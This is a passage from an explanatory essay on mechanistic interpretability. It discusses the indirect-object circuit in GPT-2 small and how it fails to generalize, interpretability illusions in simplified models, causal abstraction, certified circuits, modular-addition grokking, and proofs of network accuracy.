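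This was a prediction in the sense discussed for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, because these passages were not used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of the passages without knowing about the circuit. The prediction was also only half right. A model that followed the procedure would have removed both names and had to guess, but the language model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of cases.

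Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated why. They measured the logit difference on 200 sentences of each of three types for the model, the original circuit and a circuit they found separately for each new type.

| Sentence type | Whole model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
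| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The whole model did worse with each extra "Mary" but still favoured the right name, by odds of about 8 to 1 and then 3 to 1. The original circuit hardly got worse. On the third type it scored 2.6 times as high as the model it was meant to describe.

The knockouts had caused this. The original circuit includes a route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary", because the original sentences never contained one. When Nainani and colleagues isolated the circuit, they replaced the activity on all other routes with averages. These heads therefore received information only about "John", so the test method itself had in effect supplied the name to avoid.

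To find out how the model handles the new sentences, they repeated the search on them. The same 26 heads mattered, along with all 110 of the original connections. Each extra "Mary" added 10 connections, so the original ones made up 92% of the second circuit and 85% of the third. The new connections carry the information that "Mary" is repeated too, so the S-Inhibition Heads partly suppress the right answer, which makes the model do worse.

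The same parts therefore did the same individual jobs in the new sentences, but the three-step account of how they work together no longer held. That account needed an exclusive clause, "provided that only one name occurs twice". In the original sentences, a second "Mary" had no factual influence, in Haavelmo's terms, so no experiment on them could have revealed the missing connections.

How the model chooses between two repeated names is still partly unclear. Some S-Inhibition Heads give more weight to "John" even in the whole model, while another divides its weight about equally between the two names. One Previous Token Head responds mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of this mechanism to future work.

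### Simplified models and unfamiliar text

The original circuit overestimated the model on new sentences, but a simplification can also underestimate it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. In "([])[", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]".

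The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Friedman and colleagues simplified the numbers that one attention head uses to calculate its weights, keeping only the directions in which these numbers varied most in the training text. Researchers often simplify models this way so that they can plot and interpret them. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

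Another simplification by Friedman and colleagues erred in the opposite direction. It forced the head to put all its weight on a single bracket instead of spreading it. This version matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original model handles deep nesting.

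They found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be wider for predictions that require an exact rule, such as matching brackets, than for predictions supported by many nearby clues.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives one reason why a simplification can lose what matters. A feature can be essential to the answer while contributing little to the overall variation. In one small network, two directions were enough to preserve an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance level until the researchers kept at least four. These simplified models share the weakness of the surrogate explanations in the previous section, even though they are built from the model's own internal parts.

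### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

Anyone who says that GPT-2 small "removes repeated names" is claiming that it carries out a certain algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out what such a claim requires. In one of their examples, the task has two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

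Suppose a researcher thinks certain units in a network store whether the first pair matches. She runs the network on an input whose first pair matches and whose second doesn't, so the answer is "no". She then replaces the activity of those units with their activity from an input whose first pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, the answer should now be "yes". If the network gives the algorithm's answer after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

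In symbols, let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into values in the algorithm, and ω translates interventions in the same way. The condition is that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the maps cover. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

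The translation is easy in a network built by hand. If the first pair is x₁ and x₂, one unit can calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal only when x₁ and x₂ match, so together the units store the first result. Trained networks usually spread this information over many units. In earlier work on this task, Geiger and others found the algorithm in a trained network only after rotating the coordinates that describe its activity.

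If researchers may use any translation they like, the condition rules out almost nothing. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under modest assumptions, any network that solves a task can be translated into any algorithm that solves the same task. The assumptions are roughly that the network is large enough and that its layers lose no information.

Geiger and colleagues still accept such a translation as a minimal kind of implementation, because it lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens on untried inputs. A translation may hold only on the inputs used to find it, and a more flexible search is more likely to overfit. They expect translations to carry over better to new inputs when they are close to how the network itself uses information. In one study they cite, by Huang and colleagues, variables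 located with simple linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Geiger and colleagues do not claim that linear translations will always be the right choice.

In all the GPT-2 sentences, the repeated name is also the person giving the drink, so "output the name that is not repeated" and "output the name that is not the giver" always give the same answer. These sentences therefore can't show which rule better describes the model. The rules differ when "Mary" is repeated too, and the model's behaviour then matches neither exactly.

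### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often make stronger claims about a model than their evidence supports. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activity in one layer predicts refusals, a researcher can conclude that refusal is detectable there, but not that the layer produces it, since an earlier layer may cause both the activity and the refusals. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, she has shown an effect under the conditions she tested, but the same change may fail on a new prompt designed to get round the refusals. She may also ask whether a change would have made the model refuse one prompt, but the answer holds only for that prompt unless she has a broader account of how the model works.

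Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual evidence for a circuit shows only that knocking it out, in the way chosen, changes behaviour on the prompts tested. Researchers who find a circuit often want to go further and call it the mechanism behind the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which quantity a study measures, which interventions it uses and which rival explanations would have produced the same results.

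For GPT-2 small, the quantity measured is the average logit difference, and the main intervention replaces activity with averages from three-name sentences. One rival explanation is a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, and Wang and colleagues found it about as faithful. With these details included, their result is narrower than "how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects", but the sentences with a second "Mary" do not contradict it.

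Extending a claim about a circuit to another model requires identifying the corresponding circuit there, because the seventh head of the fourth layer may not do the same job in both models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond: they might perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar patterns of weights. Two circuits can correspond in some of these ways but not others.

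Trott tested two of them on heads that give most of their weight to the preceding token, as the Previous Token Heads do. He used Pythia models of four sizes, each trained nine times from different random starting values. Such heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Their depth in the model varied much more than when they appeared. Trott measured only where the heads put their weight, which doesn't establish what the rest of the model uses them for.

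The evidence for the whole GPT-2 circuit is more limited. In a preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that a few heads directly affected the choice of name, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### A guarantee for circuits

Automatic methods can now search for circuits, but replacing a few example sentences with equivalent ones may change the circuit they find. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee against this in *Certified Circuits*. They randomly delete most of the examples, run the search on the rest and repeat this 1,000 times. The certified circuit includes a part only if the search selects it in more than a set share τ of the runs.

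The guarantee comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of deleting each example, and suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r of them. With probability pʳ, a run contains none of the changed examples, so its result stays the same. A part's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. It stays above one half if

r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p.

For sentences like the one about Mary and John, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, which gives r = 9. After nine changes, at least 63% of runs are unaffected, so a part that the search selected in more than 90% of runs before the changes still appears in more than 53%. They state the result with 99.9% confidence because they estimate the shares from a sample of runs.

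A 53% share is a majority, but it would not pass the 90% threshold again. The proof by Anani and colleagues shows only that each certified part would keep its majority, although they describe the certified circuit as unchanged. On another task they reached r = 59 with p = 0.99 and 100 examples, so each run had only one example on average.

The guarantee covers only the examples used to find the circuit, not new inputs. It could even hinder the discovery by Nainani and colleagues. If the method had confidently excluded the connections from a second "Mary", adding nine sentences that need those connections could not have produced a majority for including them.

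Anani and colleagues tested performance on new inputs separately. On new sentences of the familiar kind, their certified circuit was always right with 13% of the model's connections, while a circuit found by an ordinary search needed 30%. On harder sentences with distracting clauses, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, the ordinary one 85% and the whole model 79%.

A circuit that outperforms the model may be useful, but it does not describe the model's mistakes. The gap between circuit and model was much larger for image recognition. On photographs chosen to fool such systems, the whole network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. These scores show that the circuits keep information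 about their class, but not that the network uses that information in the same way.

### A network with no untested inputs

No one can test every possible sentence, but some networks have so few possible inputs that a computer can check them all. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

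There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of them for training and the rest for testing. The network first memorised the training pairs and did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

By examining the network's internal numbers, they found that it turns addition into rotation. It represents each input a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, which places a on a circle, and does this for five main values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It combines the angles for a and b using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Each possible answer c then gets a score made up of terms of the form

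cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1 and, if the terms have equal weight, the score is 5. A single value of k would not separate the answers well. With only k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 out of 1, but with all five values of k it scores about 1.4 out of 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the network. Removing the five main frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

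Running the network on all 12,769 pairs shows how it behaves on every valid input, so neither the 3/n rule nor a clause about normal conditions is needed. The explanation is still useful because a complete table of answers doesn't show how the network produces them or what would happen if someone altered its internal numbers.

It also leaves open what another training run would produce. Nanda and colleagues found broadly consistent results across several network designs and other prime numbers, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for 113. But *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that networks can learn either of two algorithms. The "Clock" adds the angles, as described above. The "Pizza" uses the midpoint between the two inputs' positions on the circle, which gives a weak signal when the positions are nearly opposite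 each other.

Two such networks could give the same answer to all 12,769 questions. They are like Haavelmo's two cars, except that even a complete set of test results can't distinguish them, so someone has to look inside. Whether they count as different may depend on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm describes the various solutions.

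### Proofs built from explanations

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has nearly 17 million possible inputs. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has more than 10⁷⁰ possible inputs that are just 15 tokens long.

An explanation can shorten the proof. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied small networks trained to pick the largest number in a list. These networks work mainly by giving larger numbers more attention. Someone who knows this can calculate from a network's weights how much the largest number must stand out, then work out the greatest error everything else could cause. If that error is too small to change the answer for a whole class of inputs, the network must be right on all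 of them, including those nobody has run.

The proof also tests the explanation. It must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy, but also that small unexplained errors add up from one step to the next, which makes the method hard to extend to larger models. For addition modulo 113, trying to write a shorter proof shows how much of the network the explanation covers, even though nobody needs such a proof to trust the answers.

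A proof of this kind holds for one network and a precisely defined set of inputs. For GPT-2 small, the set could be the 15 templates with every choice of names. A proof for that set would not cover a passage that also mentions Mary's good day.
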